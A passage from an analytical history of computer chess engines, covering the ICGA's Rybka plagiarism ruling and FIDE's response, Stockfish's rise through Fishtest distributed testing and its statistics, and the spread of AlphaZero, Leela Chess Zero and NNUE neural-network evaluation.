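Rajlich's defenders, especially Riis, argued from the principle that anyone may reuse ideas. Riis called Rybka original "by any reasonable standard". Schröder, who had signed the complaint against Rajlich, came to a similar view. He wrote in *FIDE Rules on ICGA* that anyone who reverse-engineered Rybka was bound to find ideas from Fruit, because Rajlich had said they were there. He added that the ICGA had in effect convicted Rajlich on his own admission.

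Hyatt answered that the panel had looked for details of implementation, which went well beyond an idea or two. This is convincing as far as it goes, because the match in the evaluation was very close. It is less clear that everybody could have known how much copying was too much. When ChessBase asked Levy whether six copied lines would count, or 24, or 200, he declined to give a number. He said that copying a pawn evaluation procedure would be too much, but that nobody would notice a single clever line.

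Whittington asked for an explanation that a new programmer could follow. Hyatt listed three things that break the rule:

- copying code directly, apart from small pieces that the ICGA had always allowed, such as code for endgame tables
- writing a new program with the old one open in another window as a template
- translating a program into another language or another board representation

These tests are sensible, and the last exactly fits the charge against Rajlich. But Hyatt wrote them in a forum argument about the FIDE ruling, years after Rajlich's entries, and competitors in 2006 had only the word "derived" to guide them.

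Levy thought the vague rule was no excuse, because Rajlich could have named Letouzey on the form. Thanking him publicly in forums and interviews did not count. But naming him could have kept Rajlich out of the tournament. Levy told ChessBase that the ICGA would certainly have rejected the entry without Letouzey's permission, and that it would have admitted only one engine based on Fruit. So an entrant who was unsure whether his program was a derivative had a strong reason not to ask.

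The other main objection was that Rajlich's rivals had judged him. Whittington wrote that Shredder's programmer, Meyer-Kahlen, and Hiarcs's programmer, Mark Uniacke, had both voted, gained titles from the verdict and sold engines that competed with Rybka. Williamson, on the secretariat, belonged to the Hiarcs team. Levy counted at most three active competitors among the 16 voters, and noted that the other 13 had also voted guilty. He asked whether sports officials should ignore a report of doping because it came from a rival. That is a good answer to Riis's complaint that rivals had petitioned the ICGA, but in sport a rival who reports doping doesn't also vote on the case.

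Levy also argued that elite chess programmers were best equipped to judge, and that excluding them would have weakened the investigation. But the panel's active members included two experts from outside competitive computer chess: Watkins, who had assembled much of the evidence, and Wylie Garvin, a games programmer at Ubisoft. The ICGA could have asked a few such people to vote and used Rajlich's competitors only as witnesses.

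Few of his supporters took part in the process. Whittington applied to join the panel, and Levy was in favour, but the secretariat turned him down because of rude remarks in his application emails. Whittington declined a later invitation to reapply. Levy wrote in January 2012 that Schröder had asked to leave the panel, while ChessBase's interviewer said that the ICGA had removed him for publishing the names of some voters. Levy agreed that Schröder had broken the panel's terms by naming them.

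Both sides of the published debate involved parties with a stake in the case. ChessBase, which carried Riis's four articles, sold Rybka, and Levy complained that it had refused his first article on the case. SonofPearl's *Rybka Ban Reaffirmed by ICGA* reported replies to Riis by Levy and Watkins, both of whom had taken part in the investigation. In their assessment of the case, van den Herik and colleagues cited the principle that nobody should be a judge in his own cause and concluded that the ICGA had met it. Levy, however, acknowledged that the process could be improved, and said that future panels would be smaller and would consist of people who took part.

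Rajlich hurt his case by refusing to defend himself in detail. He had five months to show how his evaluation function differed from Fruit's, and he was the only person who might have had the source code to prove it. The finding that he broke Rule 2 in 2006 and 2007 therefore looks sound under the ICGA's own reading of "derived", even though rivals helped to make it.

The affair also left open whether every new author should have to redo work that others had already done. The reporter for The Week in Chess raised this question in *Rybka banned by International Games Federation*, pointing out that Rybka was far from the only engine with elements of older programs.

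### FIDE's ruling

Rajlich and Whittington complained about the ICGA to FIDE, the international chess federation. At a meeting that ended on 1 July 2012, FIDE's Ethics Commission registered the complaint and asked for more information (FIDE, 2012). By the end of 2013 the commission had agreed to hear the complaint under a paragraph about officials who are not impartial and responsible, according to the chess blog Chess for All Ages (2013). It decided the case in 2014 and delivered the judgment in 2015.

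The commission treated Rule 2 as a tournament rule that only the ICGA had authority over, so it did not review the disqualification. It also found no evidence that the executive committee was biased, and dismissed that part of the complaint. But it held that the life ban violated FIDE's Code of Ethics, because the ICGA had imposed it "in absence of a clear statutory basis" and "without sufficient procedural guarantees" (extract in Chess for All Ages, *The Rybka*, 2015). The commission warned the ICGA and invited it to change its statutes.

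Both sides claimed support from the ruling. In the forum thread about it, Hyatt denied that there was any ruling against the ICGA. He said FIDE objected only that the ICGA had not written its penalties down, so FIDE's own three-year limit applied. He thought a life ban would be acceptable once the rules mentioned it. A lawyer who posts as syzygy replied that the commission had plainly found a violation and imposed a sanction. He also thought its refusal to look at the disqualification gave the ICGA no support, because by the same reasoning the ICGA could take away Hyatt's 1983 title and FIDE would not intervene.

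The lawyer's argument is stronger. Hyatt's reading leaves out the commission's words about procedural guarantees, which concern how the ICGA treated Rajlich as well as the missing list of penalties. But Rajlich's supporters had no grounds to claim that FIDE had cleared him or found the judges biased. Outsiders had little chance to check either side's claims, because FIDE had not allowed the parties to publish the full judgment and each side quoted the passages that suited it.

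The charter of the ICGA's investigation panel mentioned bans of any length, but it was drawn up in 2011, after all five championships, so a competitor in 2006 could not have known from it what he was risking. The ban was also severe by FIDE's standards. In July 2012 the same commission had punished three Frenchmen in a case involving games at the 2010 Chess Olympiad, and the longest exclusion was three years.

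### The new Rule 2

The ICGA had already rewritten Rule 2 for the 2013 championship in Yokohama. A program still had to be its developers' original work, but it could now include other people's code and data if the developers had "a legal right of use". They had to name its source and all the other developers they knew of. The tournament director could exclude an undeclared derivative if it was close enough to the program it was based on to amount to "unfair competition".

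Several changes addressed problems from the Rybka case. The director could demand the compiled program as well as the source, test it for similarity, and send the code to experts in confidence. Developers had to keep their source code for a year after the tournament. The ICGA also began sending all applicants the list of entries and giving them about two weeks to object, with reasons, before the championship. Under this system, Rybka's rivals could have raised their suspicions in 2006, when the code was recent and only one title was at stake.

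The new wording did not define "derived" either, and it may have created a loophole. In the thread on FIDE's ruling, michiguel argued that anyone could now enter a modified Stockfish without permission, because the GPL gives everyone a legal right to use the code and the entrant would only have to name the authors. Muller agreed that the rule seemed to allow this, but was fairly sure the ICGA had not intended it. If they read the rule correctly, Rajlich could have entered an engine built on Fruit in 2013 by naming Letouzey on the entry form.

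## How did Stockfish overtake the commercial engines?

Stockfish was open source from its first release in November 2008, yet closed engines stayed ahead of it for more than five years. It won its first TCEC title in May 2014, traded the title with Komodo and Houdini over the next three years, and beat both by wide margins in 2018. Its code had been public all along, but early in 2013 its developers changed their testing method and began trying each proposed change on computers lent by volunteers.

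### From Glaurung to Stockfish

Tord Romstad, the Norwegian programmer who had helped to spread late move reductions, released Glaurung in 2004 and published its source under the GPL. In November 2008 Marco Costalba, an Italian, released a modified version of Glaurung 2.1 as Stockfish 1.0. The GPL allowed this without Romstad's permission. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish* page, the name refers to the fish that Norway has long sold to Italy, and also to Rybka ("little fish"), then the strongest engine.

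Romstad and Costalba developed Glaurung and Stockfish side by side for a few weeks and exchanged improvements. Romstad then gave up Glaurung and joined Costalba on Stockfish. Joona Kiiski merged Smaug, his own Glaurung derivative, into Stockfish early in 2009. Derivatives had repeatedly caused trouble at the ICGA's championships, but these three programmers combined their related engines.

The wiki places the first Stockfish among the top twenty engines. It improved quickly, then got stuck behind the leading closed engines. In February 2011 Larry Kaufman, who worked on the closed engine Komodo, started a forum thread asking why the engines derived from IPPOLIT were stronger than Stockfish. The developers reported small gains on the Stockfish blog in this period. They measured a gain of 10 points for version 2.2, released in December 2011, and described the gain from version 2.3 in September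 2012 as "very limited". Their testing was also easily interrupted. They released version 2.0 earlier than planned, on 1 January 2011, because their test set-up would be down for a couple of weeks over the New Year.

### Fishtest

In March 2013 Gary Linscott, a contributor to Stockfish, announced a distributed testing system that he and other developers had built in a few weeks. In the forum thread *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing*, Costalba called it the third milestone in opening up the project. The first was publishing the source of each Glaurung release, and the second was opening Stockfish's development version so that people could follow every change. With the testing system, people could also see which ideas the developers tried and which failed.

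Costalba, in *Fishtest Distributed Testing Framework*, described how the system worked, and the Fishtest documentation describes much the same process today:

1. A contributor copies Stockfish's source code and changes it. The change is called a patch. The contributor then registers a test on the Fishtest website and chooses the time limit and the opening book.
2. Volunteers' computers run a small program called the worker. It downloads the current engine, the patched engine, the opening book and a tool that manages games, and normally compiles both engines itself.
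3. The worker measures the computer's speed and adjusts the clock, so that slow and fast machines play games of about the same quality.
4. It plays a batch of games between the two versions and sends the results to the server.
5. The server adds up the results from all the machines and stops the test once the evidence for or against the patch is strong enough.
6. A patch that passes with about 15 seconds a side for the whole game has to pass again with about 60 seconds.
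7. The maintainers can then add the patch to the official code, and the next patch has to beat the new version.

Jon Dart, who wrote the engine Arasan, replied to Costalba that his own testing framework, "if you can call it that", was a few scripts.

### When does a test stop?

Most improvements to a strong engine are tiny. Linscott wrote in November 2017 that Fishtest could detect gains of two or three Elo points. A gain of two points raises the expected score from 50% to only about 50.29%.

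Each game gives the patched engine 0, ½ or 1 point. If about 36% of the games are draws, the standard deviation of a single game's score is 0.4, and the average score over *n* games has a standard error of 0.4/√*n*. A gain of 2 Elo points raises the average score by about 0.0029, which equals two standard errors after about 77,000 games. Even then, a patch that really gains 2 Elo points would pass a two-standard-error threshold only half the time, because its measured gain is as likely to fall below the true gain as above it. To limit the chances of accepting a useless patch and of rejecting one that gains 2 Elo points to 5% each, a test of fixed length would need about 209,000 games.

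Fishtest needs fewer games because it uses a sequential probability ratio test, which checks the evidence as the games come in. The test compares two hypotheses, for example that the patch gains nothing and that it gains 2 points. The server calculates how many times as probable the results so far would be under the second hypothesis as under the first, and takes the natural logarithm. This log-likelihood ratio starts at 0. The server accepts the patch if the ratio reaches +2.94, rejects it if the ratio reaches −2.94, and otherwise schedules more games.

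With a 5% risk of accepting a worthless patch and a 5% risk of rejecting a good one, the test's upper bound is ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19, or about 2.94, and its lower bound is about −2.94. The test therefore ends when the results are 19 times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other.

For small gains, a simple formula gives nearly the right value:

log-likelihood ratio ≈ *n* × *g* × (*x* − *g*/2) / *σ*²

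Here *n* is the number of games, *g* is the extra score that the second hypothesis predicts (0.0029 for 2 points), *x* is the extra score so far, and *σ* is the standard deviation of a single game's score. Suppose the patched engine has scored 50.4% after 50,000 games. The ratio is about 2.3, so the test continues. At 50.5%, the ratio would be 3.2 and the patch would have passed already. At 49.8%, the ratio would be −3.1 and the patch would have failed.

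The official account, Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, treats the ratio as a random walk. The same approximation gives the average length of a test of this kind:

| True effect of the patch | Average number of games | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Loses 2 points | 38,000 | about 0.01% |
| No effect | 102,000 | 5% |
| Gains 1 point | 167,000 | 50% |
| Gains 2 points | 102,000 | 95% |
| Gains 4 points | 38,000 | nearly 100% |

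The system uses little computing time to reject clearly bad patches and the most on those that fall between the two hypotheses. If both stages ran with 5% error rates, about 25 out of 10,000 worthless patches would pass both. Linscott said that developers used to make ten changes and, with luck, two or three were good enough to make up for the others.

In 2019 the developers started counting games in pairs. The two engines play each opening twice with colours reversed, and the server treats the pair as one result with five possible values, from two losses to two wins. An opening that favours White helps each engine once, and most of its effect cancels out. The server also runs a chi-squared test to find computers whose results differ suspiciously from the rest.

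A patch from December 2025, recorded in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20251228-1359* (2025), illustrates the rule. It passed the short test after 14,992 games, with a ratio of 2.97 and a gain of 6.3 points, and the long test after 41,146 games, with a ratio of 2.94 and a gain of 2.6 points. After tidying up the code, the contributor repeated the short test, which took 46,728 games and showed a gain of 2.3 points. The contributor thought the first result "was probably a fluke". A test that stops as soon as the results look good tends to stop during a lucky run, so it reliably picks out improvements but exaggerates their size.

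In the patch's first test, counting games in pairs lowered the standard deviation per game from 0.36 to 0.24, which more than halves the number of games needed for a given precision.

### Contributors, computers and rating points

Linscott reported soon after the announcement that up to six computers were testing. The network then grew quickly, according to release notes for Stockfish 4 and Stockfish 11, old versions of two wikis that Chess for All Ages (2015) quoted, the Chessprogramming wiki, and a 2017 post in the thread *SF Progression since Fishtest inception*:

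| Date | Computing | People |
|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | Up to 6 computers | |
| August 2013 | Up to 41 machines with 136 cores | 14 developers credited in version 4 |
| May 2014 | | 744 testers and 52 developers |
| April 2015 | 250 years of processor time and 165 million games in total | |
| 2017 | Usually 400 to 600 cores | |
| June 2018 | | 1,130 testers and 162 developers |
| 2019 | Up to 17,466 cores playing 25,600 games a minute | |

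One volunteer, Bojun Guo, caused the jump in 2019 by connecting a whole data centre.

The best record of Stockfish's improvement is Adam Hair's *SF Progression since Fishtest inception*, published in early 2017. It reports a tournament between 57 versions of the engine, most of them about a month apart. Each pair played 100 games on the same type of processor, with about a minute per side, for a total of 159,600 games. Each version's rating had a margin of error of six to eight points.

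Stockfish had made no progress in the five months before Fishtest. Version 2.3.1, from September 2012, and the development version of 21 February 2013 had the same rating. The versions from December and January were 32 and 19 points weaker, so some of the changes that the developers made in that time had probably done harm without their noticing. Then the rating rose:

| Period | Gain in Hair's tests |
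|---|---|
| February 2013 to February 2014 | 216 |
| February 2014 to February 2015 | 84 |
| February 2015 to February 2016 | 80 |
| February 2016 to February 2017 | 90 |

Forum members disagreed about whether Stockfish had gained 80 or 120 points a year. It gained an average of about 118 a year over the four years, but nearly half of the total came in the first year, and it gained between 80 and 90 in each later year.

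When Linscott announced Fishtest, the programmer Steve Maughan predicted a gain of 200 points within 12 to 18 months. Costalba expected much less. Maughan was right by Hair's figures, but those came only from games between Stockfish versions, which usually make improvements look larger. On the CCRL rating list, where Stockfish plays other engines, it gained about 120 points in the first year.

Linscott counted more than 20,000 tests by November 2017. If each accepted patch added two or three points, Hair's total of about 470 points would have taken about 160 to 240 patches, or roughly one for every hundred tests. The real number was probably higher, because the developers also accepted changes that only made the code simpler. Version 4 had 169 fewer lines than version 3, and the next release, Stockfish DD, had 291 fewer than version 4, although the developers expected both to be clearly stronger.

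### Komodo, Houdini and TCEC

Houdini had beaten Rybka in the first two TCEC finals. The other strong closed engine was Komodo, which Don Dailey and Larry Kaufman had first called Doch. ChessBase (2017) recounts that Dailey brought Mark Lefler into the team in October 2013. Dailey died on 22 November, shortly before Komodo won its first TCEC title. The Stockfish developers dedicated their next release to him and named it Stockfish DD, after his initials.

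In each TCEC season, the two best engines from the qualifying stages meet in a final and play every opening once with each colour. These are the finals up to 2019:

| Season | Ended | Winner | Runner-up | Score | Winner's wins and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feb 2011 | Houdini | Rybka | 23½–16½ | 12–5 |
| 2 | Apr 2011 | Houdini | Rybka | 22–18 | 9–5 |
| 4 | May 2013 | Houdini | Stockfish | 25–23 | 6–4 |
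| 5 | Dec 2013 | Komodo | Stockfish | 25–23 | 10–8 |
| 6 | May 2014 | Stockfish | Komodo | 35½–28½ | 13–6 |
| 7 | Dec 2014 | Komodo | Stockfish | 33½–30½ | 7–4 |
| 8 | Nov 2015 | Komodo | Stockfish | 53½–46½ | 9–2 |
| 9 | Dec 2016 | Stockfish | Houdini | 54½–45½ | 17–8 |
| 10 | Dec 2017 | Houdini | Komodo | 53–47 | 15–9 |
| 11 | Apr 2018 | Stockfish | Houdini | 59–41 | 20–2 |
| 12 | Jul 2018 | Stockfish | Komodo | 60–40 | 29–9 |
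| 13 | Nov 2018 | Stockfish | Komodo | 55–45 | 16–6 |
| 14 | Feb 2019 | Stockfish | Leela Chess Zero | 50½–49½ | 10–9 |
| 15 | May 2019 | Leela Chess Zero | Stockfish | 53½–46½ | 14–7 |
| 16 | Oct 2019 | Stockfish | AllieStein | 54½–45½ | 14–5 |

The organisers never finished season 3. Leela Chess Zero and AllieStein use neural networks, and neither Komodo nor Houdini reached a final in 2019.

The finals before 2018 are weaker evidence than they look. The most lopsided was Komodo's nine wins to two in 2015. If two engines are equally strong, each decisive game is like a coin toss, and a result at least that lopsided would occur about once in 15 finals. Stockfish's 20 wins to two against Houdini would occur by chance about once in 8,000 finals.

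Other tests also showed the three engines close in strength until then. In January 2014 a forum member named Tom reported in *TESTING STOCKFISH DEVELOPMENT 290114 = 480 GAMES* that a development version of Stockfish had scored 54.7% against Houdini 4 and 60.3% against Komodo. It played only 160 games against each, so its 33-point Elo advantage over Houdini was within the margin of error. On the CCRL list of September 2017, Komodo was rated 3440, Stockfish 3423 and Houdini 3411.

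Stockfish missed the season 10 final in 2017 even though it lost no games in the deciding stage. It drew too often with weaker engines and finished half a point behind Houdini and Komodo. In the same month it won a faster tournament on Chess.com, beating Houdini in the final by three wins to two with 15 draws. That score is almost no evidence that it was stronger. TCEC's organisers later cancelled the results of Houdini 5 and 6 over plagiarism allegations.

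### Why Stockfish, and why then?

Most of the explanations are partly true, but the dates count against several of them as the main cause. The easiest to test is that Stockfish won with methods from reverse-engineered engines. Its developers could read IPPOLIT's source from May 2009 and may have learned from it. But every rival could read it too, and Houdart, who drew on the same code, stayed ahead of Stockfish for years. Stockfish caught up only four years after the source became available.

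Stockfish was open throughout the years when it trailed, so open code alone does not explain the timing either. The open code also helped competitors. Houdart acknowledged that Houdini owed ideas to Stockfish, and Costalba wanted Fishtest to help other engines too, because he thought an advantage for just one engine could not be called a milestone for the community.

Open code became more useful in 2013, when Fishtest gave outsiders a way to test their ideas. The developers named eight contributors in the notes for Stockfish 3, most of whom had joined within weeks of Fishtest's announcement, and 30 in the notes for Stockfish 5 a year later. Linscott argued that a system like Fishtest is only possible with an open engine, so letting everyone read the ideas had become an advantage.

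A developer of a closed-source engine could have used volunteers' computers, because Fishtest could also send out compiled engines. But he would have had to give each experimental version to strangers, any of whom could have reverse-engineered it. In the discussion of Hair's results, someone asked whether Stockfish would have dominated more if it had been private. Another member thought it might have if its developers had kept so many people involved and nobody had leaked the source, which he called "two big conditionals".

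The donated computers mattered less at the start than their number suggests. Houdart wrote in March 2013 that mass testing was a "necessary evil" that anyone could afford, since a couple of cheap servers could play 100,000 games a day, and that the hard part was finding good ideas. He was talking about very fast games, because two eight-core servers could play that many only at about 14 seconds a game. At Fishtest's slower setting, a game takes about two minutes, and an average test of a 2-point gain takes 102,000 games. The two servers would need nine days for that test, and the 136 cores of August 2013 would need about 25 hours.

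Fishtest had a speed advantage, but a professional could have bought a similar one. Stockfish made its largest gains in the first year, when the volunteer network was small. In August 2013 the developers credited the public part of their method, writing that no amount of hardware could have produced the improvement without it. They had an interest in thanking their volunteers, but the first-year figures support their claim. As the remaining gains became smaller, each took more games to detect, so free computing probably became more important.

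Better testing fits the timing best. Stockfish's strength was flat until February 2013, then rose almost every month, and its testing method changed exactly between those two periods. But other engines benefited from better testing too. Kai Laskos, commenting on Hair's results, noted that Komodo and Houdini had improved almost as fast, and credited the sound testing tools that had become available to everyone over about five years. Better testing is therefore a much better explanation of how Stockfish caught up than of why it pulled away in 2018.

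By then the closed engines depended on very few people, and one engine, Houdini, had stopped improving. Houdini 6.03 won TCEC season 10 in December 2017, lost to Stockfish by 18 points in April 2018, and was still Houdini's entry in a TCEC cup in January 2019. Stockfish was gaining only about 50 rating points a year, less than before, but that was enough against an engine that wasn't improving. Komodo's developers kept working on their engine, but it lost finals to Stockfish by 20 points and by 10.

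The decline of the market for paid engines may have helped Stockfish, though it can't be why Stockfish first overtook them. ChessBase was still selling Houdini, Komodo and Fritz in late 2017, and the first two were about as strong as Stockfish. But the interface it sold with Fritz could also run Stockfish, which was free, so buyers had less and less reason to pay for a strong engine. The Chessprogramming wiki suggests that professional authors turned to other features and to online play instead.

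Development of a closed engine could also stop when its author lost interest. Anthony Cozzie, whose Zappa had beaten Rybka in a match in 2007, gave up chess programming in January 2008 and passed his source code to Zach Wegner. Wegner entered it in the 2010 world championship as Rondo, but development went no further. Stockfish's development continued after Costalba resigned as maintainer in June 2014, less than three weeks after the engine's first TCEC title. Volunteers soon set up a new official repository, and version 6, released the following January, was 50 points stronger than version 5.

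## How did neural-network methods reach every strong engine?

In 2017 the leading engines, open and closed, still scored positions with handwritten formulas. Within three years they were using neural networks, which are chains of additions and multiplications whose weights a computer sets by training. The networks arrived by two routes. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a large one for special chips and published papers about it but did not release the program, so volunteers had to rebuild it. Yu Nasu, a Japanese programmer, designed a small one called NNUE for shogi (Japanese chess), and other programmers adapted it to chess.

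### How AlphaZero learned

Chess programmers had tried networks before. Matthew Lai's engine Giraffe taught itself to play about as well as an international master. But a network takes much longer than a handwritten formula to score a position, so alpha-beta engines that used one could not compete. Lai and 12 others wrote the December 2017 preprint that described DeepMind's program, AlphaZero.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, did without both the handwritten evaluation and alpha-beta search. AlphaZero's network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and a value for the position, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. It learned as follows:

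1. The network starts with random weights, and AlphaZero knows only the rules of chess.
2. AlphaZero plays against itself. Before each move it runs 800 simulations. A simulation follows moves that have a high value, a high probability or few earlier visits until it reaches a new position. The network scores that position, and the score goes into the average of every move on the way there.
3. AlphaZero picks its move according to how many simulations tried each one.
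4. After the game, the computer adjusts the weights. It moves the network's values closer to the actual result, and its probabilities closer to each move's share of the simulations.
5. AlphaZero plays its next games with the new weights.

The fourth step reduces this quantity, which measures the network's error:

error = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

Here *z* is the result of the game and *v* is the value that the network predicted. For each move, *π* is the share of simulations that chose it and *p* is the probability that the network gave it. The last term is a small penalty on large network weights, *θ*. Suppose AlphaZero won a game from a position that the network had valued at 0.2. The first term is then 0.8², or 0.64. If every simulation chose a move that the network had given a probability of 0.1, the second term is 2.3. With a probability of 0.5, it would be 0.7.

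A network plays worse when it picks moves without searching than when it searches with 800 simulations. It can therefore learn from its own search, and the search then improves because it starts from better estimates.

To train AlphaZero, DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's tensor processing units, chips made for neural networks, to play 44 million games in nine hours. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours. The full run took 45,000 chip-hours, or about five years on one chip.

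### A disputed match, and a second one

DeepMind then had AlphaZero play 100 games against Stockfish 8. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's founders, sent the chess journalist Peter Doggers a long criticism of the 100-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, which Doggers printed in full in *AlphaZero Chess*. Romstad objected that each side had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not use its code for deciding when to spend more time on a move. DeepMind had also used a year-old version of Stockfish and run it on far more parallel threads than anyone had seriously tested, with too little memory for storing the positions it had already searched. Romstad thought normal conditions would have produced many more draws. According to Chess.com's report *Google's AlphaZero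 Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*, the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura called the match "dishonest" because Stockfish had no opening book, though he did not think a book would have changed the winner.

DeepMind answered most of these objections a year later with the full paper in the journal *Science*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. ChessBase supplied the figure for Stockfish's memory in the new match:

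| | 2017 preprint | 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's memory for stored positions | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.5% |
| Advantage in rating points | about 100 | about 52 |

ChessBase called the second result roughly the same as the first and put it at 104 Elo points, but a score of 57.5% corresponds to about half that. The fairer conditions probably account for much of the drop from the first result, though longer games also tend to produce more draws.

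AlphaZero also won a match that began from the openings of the 2016 TCEC final, but by only about 31 Elo points (17 wins, 8 losses and 75 draws). Kai Laskos, who had used move comparisons to sort engines into families, thought this the most reliable of DeepMind's results. In the forum thread *Alphazero news* (2018), he guessed that Stockfish 10, the newest version, would have beaten Stockfish 8 by about 60 points from the same openings, though he did not conclude that it would beat AlphaZero. DeepMind had tested AlphaZero against a development version of Stockfish from January 2018 and won easily, but AlphaZero played no public matches against later versions. By the time the paper appeared, AlphaZero's lead over the best public engine may have been small or gone.

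### Rebuilding AlphaZero from a paper

DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), offered the paper, 210 of the games against Stockfish and some artwork, but not the program or the network's weights. The paper's supplement contained pseudocode, an outline of the algorithm that a programmer still has to turn into a working program.

Romstad had found the preprint "a little disheartening" for hobbyists, because they could not afford the hardware to create such an engine, but he thought an open project with a large network of volunteers' computers might manage it. Gary Linscott, who had announced Fishtest, started one within weeks. He adapted Leela Zero, a Go program that Gian-Carlo Pascutto had built by following an earlier DeepMind paper, and released Leela Chess Zero under the GPL in January 2018. Volunteers' computers played the training games and sent them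 to a central server. According to ChessBase's article *Leela Chess Zero*, one person could hardly have done this even with a room full of machines, and turning DeepMind's explanations into code was also hard.

The *Science* paper compares the speed of one of DeepMind's chips with that of a Titan V graphics card. Based on DeepMind's figures, one volunteer with a Titan V would have needed about five years to play AlphaZero's training games, and 100 volunteers about 19 days, if their software was as efficient. Those estimates are for a single run with the right settings, which the volunteers didn't have.

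One missing number controls how much the search explores. At each step, a simulation picks the move with the highest total of

*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

*Q* is the move's average value so far and *P* the network's probability for it. *N* counts the simulations that have passed through the position, and *n* those that tried this move. The constant *c* sets the weight of exploration. In an invented example, 100 simulations have passed through a position, and the network gives two moves a probability of 0.5 each:

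| Move | *Q* | *n* | Total if *c* = 1 | Total if *c* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 60 | 0.68 | 1.01 |
| B | 0.50 | 39 | 0.63 | 1.13 |

With the low constant, the next simulation tries A, which has done better so far, and with the high constant it tries B. If the constant is too low, the search misses good moves, and if it is too high, the search wastes time on bad ones.

The preprint did not give this number. Leela's developers judged that they had set it too low in one training run, then raised it to 5 in the next, which never really worked, as Leela Chess Zero's *Leela in December* (2019) relates. The *Science* paper revealed that AlphaZero had used 2.4 in the scale that Leela's developers used, and that the number grows as the search gets larger. It also settled two other questions:

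- After the first 15 moves of each side, AlphaZero always played the move it thought best. Leela had kept some randomness throughout its training games, and the developers blamed this for its poor endgames.
- AlphaZero treated a move that it had not yet tried as losing. Leela had estimated a value from the position before it.

The developers spent about ten days on experiments with the new settings and concluded that "AlphaZero parameters are good".

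By then Leela had made no real progress for almost six months, and volunteers had begun to leave. The gaps in the preprint caused only part of this delay. An earlier run had contained bugs, and the developers had changed settings partway through others, which made the results hard to interpret. Each mistake also delayed them far longer than it would have delayed DeepMind, which could have repeated a failed run the next day. DeepMind reduced AlphaZero's learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, three times in nine hours. In the run of late 2018, Leela's developers made their first reduction on 1 November and their second on 19 December.

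Leela still caught up. In December 2018, in *Alphazero news*, Laskos estimated that Leela did about as well against Stockfish as AlphaZero had, if Leela had two to three times the hardware advantage. Two months later it lost the TCEC final to Stockfish by one point, and in May 2019, 17 months after the preprint, it won the title. It won again in April 2020, by 52½ to 47½, in a season when TCEC gave it four graphics cards and Stockfish 88 processor cores. There is no exact way to equate the two kinds of hardware, so these results show that the engines were close but not which was better.

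### How NNUE avoids most of the work

Leela needed a graphics card to play at full strength, but most chess players analysed on ordinary processors. NNUE, a scrambled acronym for "efficiently updatable neural network", suits those processors because it keeps alpha-beta search and replaces only the evaluation function.

The inputs to the network are yes-or-no facts such as "there is a white knight on f3 and the white king is on g1". The first networks in Stockfish had about 41,000 of these for each side's king, of which at most 30 can be true at once, because there are at most 30 pieces besides the kings. Each input has its own list of 256 weights, and the first layer is the sum of the lists for the true inputs, plus a fixed list of constants.

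An ordinary move changes very few inputs. When a knight goes from g1 to f3, one input becomes false and another becomes true. So the engine keeps the old sums and corrects them:

new sums = old sums − weights for the knight on g1 + weights for the knight on f3

Suppose that the lists had only two weights each instead of 256, and that all the numbers are invented:

| | First sum | Second sum |
|---|---|---|
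| Before the move | 20 | 7 |
| Subtract the knight on g1 | −3 | +1 |
| Add the knight on f3 | +5 | +2 |
| After the move | 22 | 10 |

With 30 pieces on the board, computing the first layer from scratch takes 30 × 256 = 7,680 additions for each king. Correcting the previous total after a move takes 512, a fifteenth as many. A capture takes 768, because the engine must also subtract the captured piece's weights. When a king moves, all the inputs for that king change, so the engine recomputes that king's half of the layer from scratch. It calculates the remaining layers in full every time, but they are very small.

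This arithmetic suits search well because an engine reaches each new position by making a single move. It can also save the old sums and restore them when it takes the move back.

### From shogi to Stockfish

*Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues, 2025) credits Nasu with the design and dates it to 2018. Shogi programmers already had experience with learned evaluation functions. Nasu described his work in Japanese, which may have kept some chess programmers from noticing it. Somebody ported it to chess in about 2019, according to a May 2020 forum post quoted in Chess for All Ages (2020), but it attracted little attention for another year.

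Then it spread very fast. In the summer of 2020 volunteers trained networks of their own and tested them, and the Chessprogramming wiki describes growing enthusiasm as the results came in. On 6 August the Stockfish developers added NNUE to the official code. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* thanks the shogi programmers, known as ynasu87, nodchip and yaneurao, and reports two large tests against the handwritten evaluation:

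| Test on Fishtest | Games | Gain in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds a side plus 0.1 per move, one thread | 60,000 | 92.8 |
| 20 seconds a side plus 0.2 per move, eight threads | 40,000 | 89.5 |

The margins of error were about two points. Stockfish had gained 80 to 90 points a year in the mid-2010s, so this one change equaled about a year of earlier progress. Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the engine made this gain even though it now searched only half as many positions per second.

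Stockfish 12 followed in September, with NNUE switched on by default. Its developers wrote that, against Stockfish 11, it would typically win at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost. Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* gives the total gain over version 11, including the effect of changes other than NNUE. In October, Stockfish beat Leela by nine points in the TCEC final.

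The developers used both methods for a while. A patch from August 2020 sent only positions with fairly even material to the network and left the rest to the faster handwritten formula. The network kept improving, and by August 2023 the handwritten formula was about 250 points weaker, according to Stockfish's documentation, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. The developers then deleted the formula.

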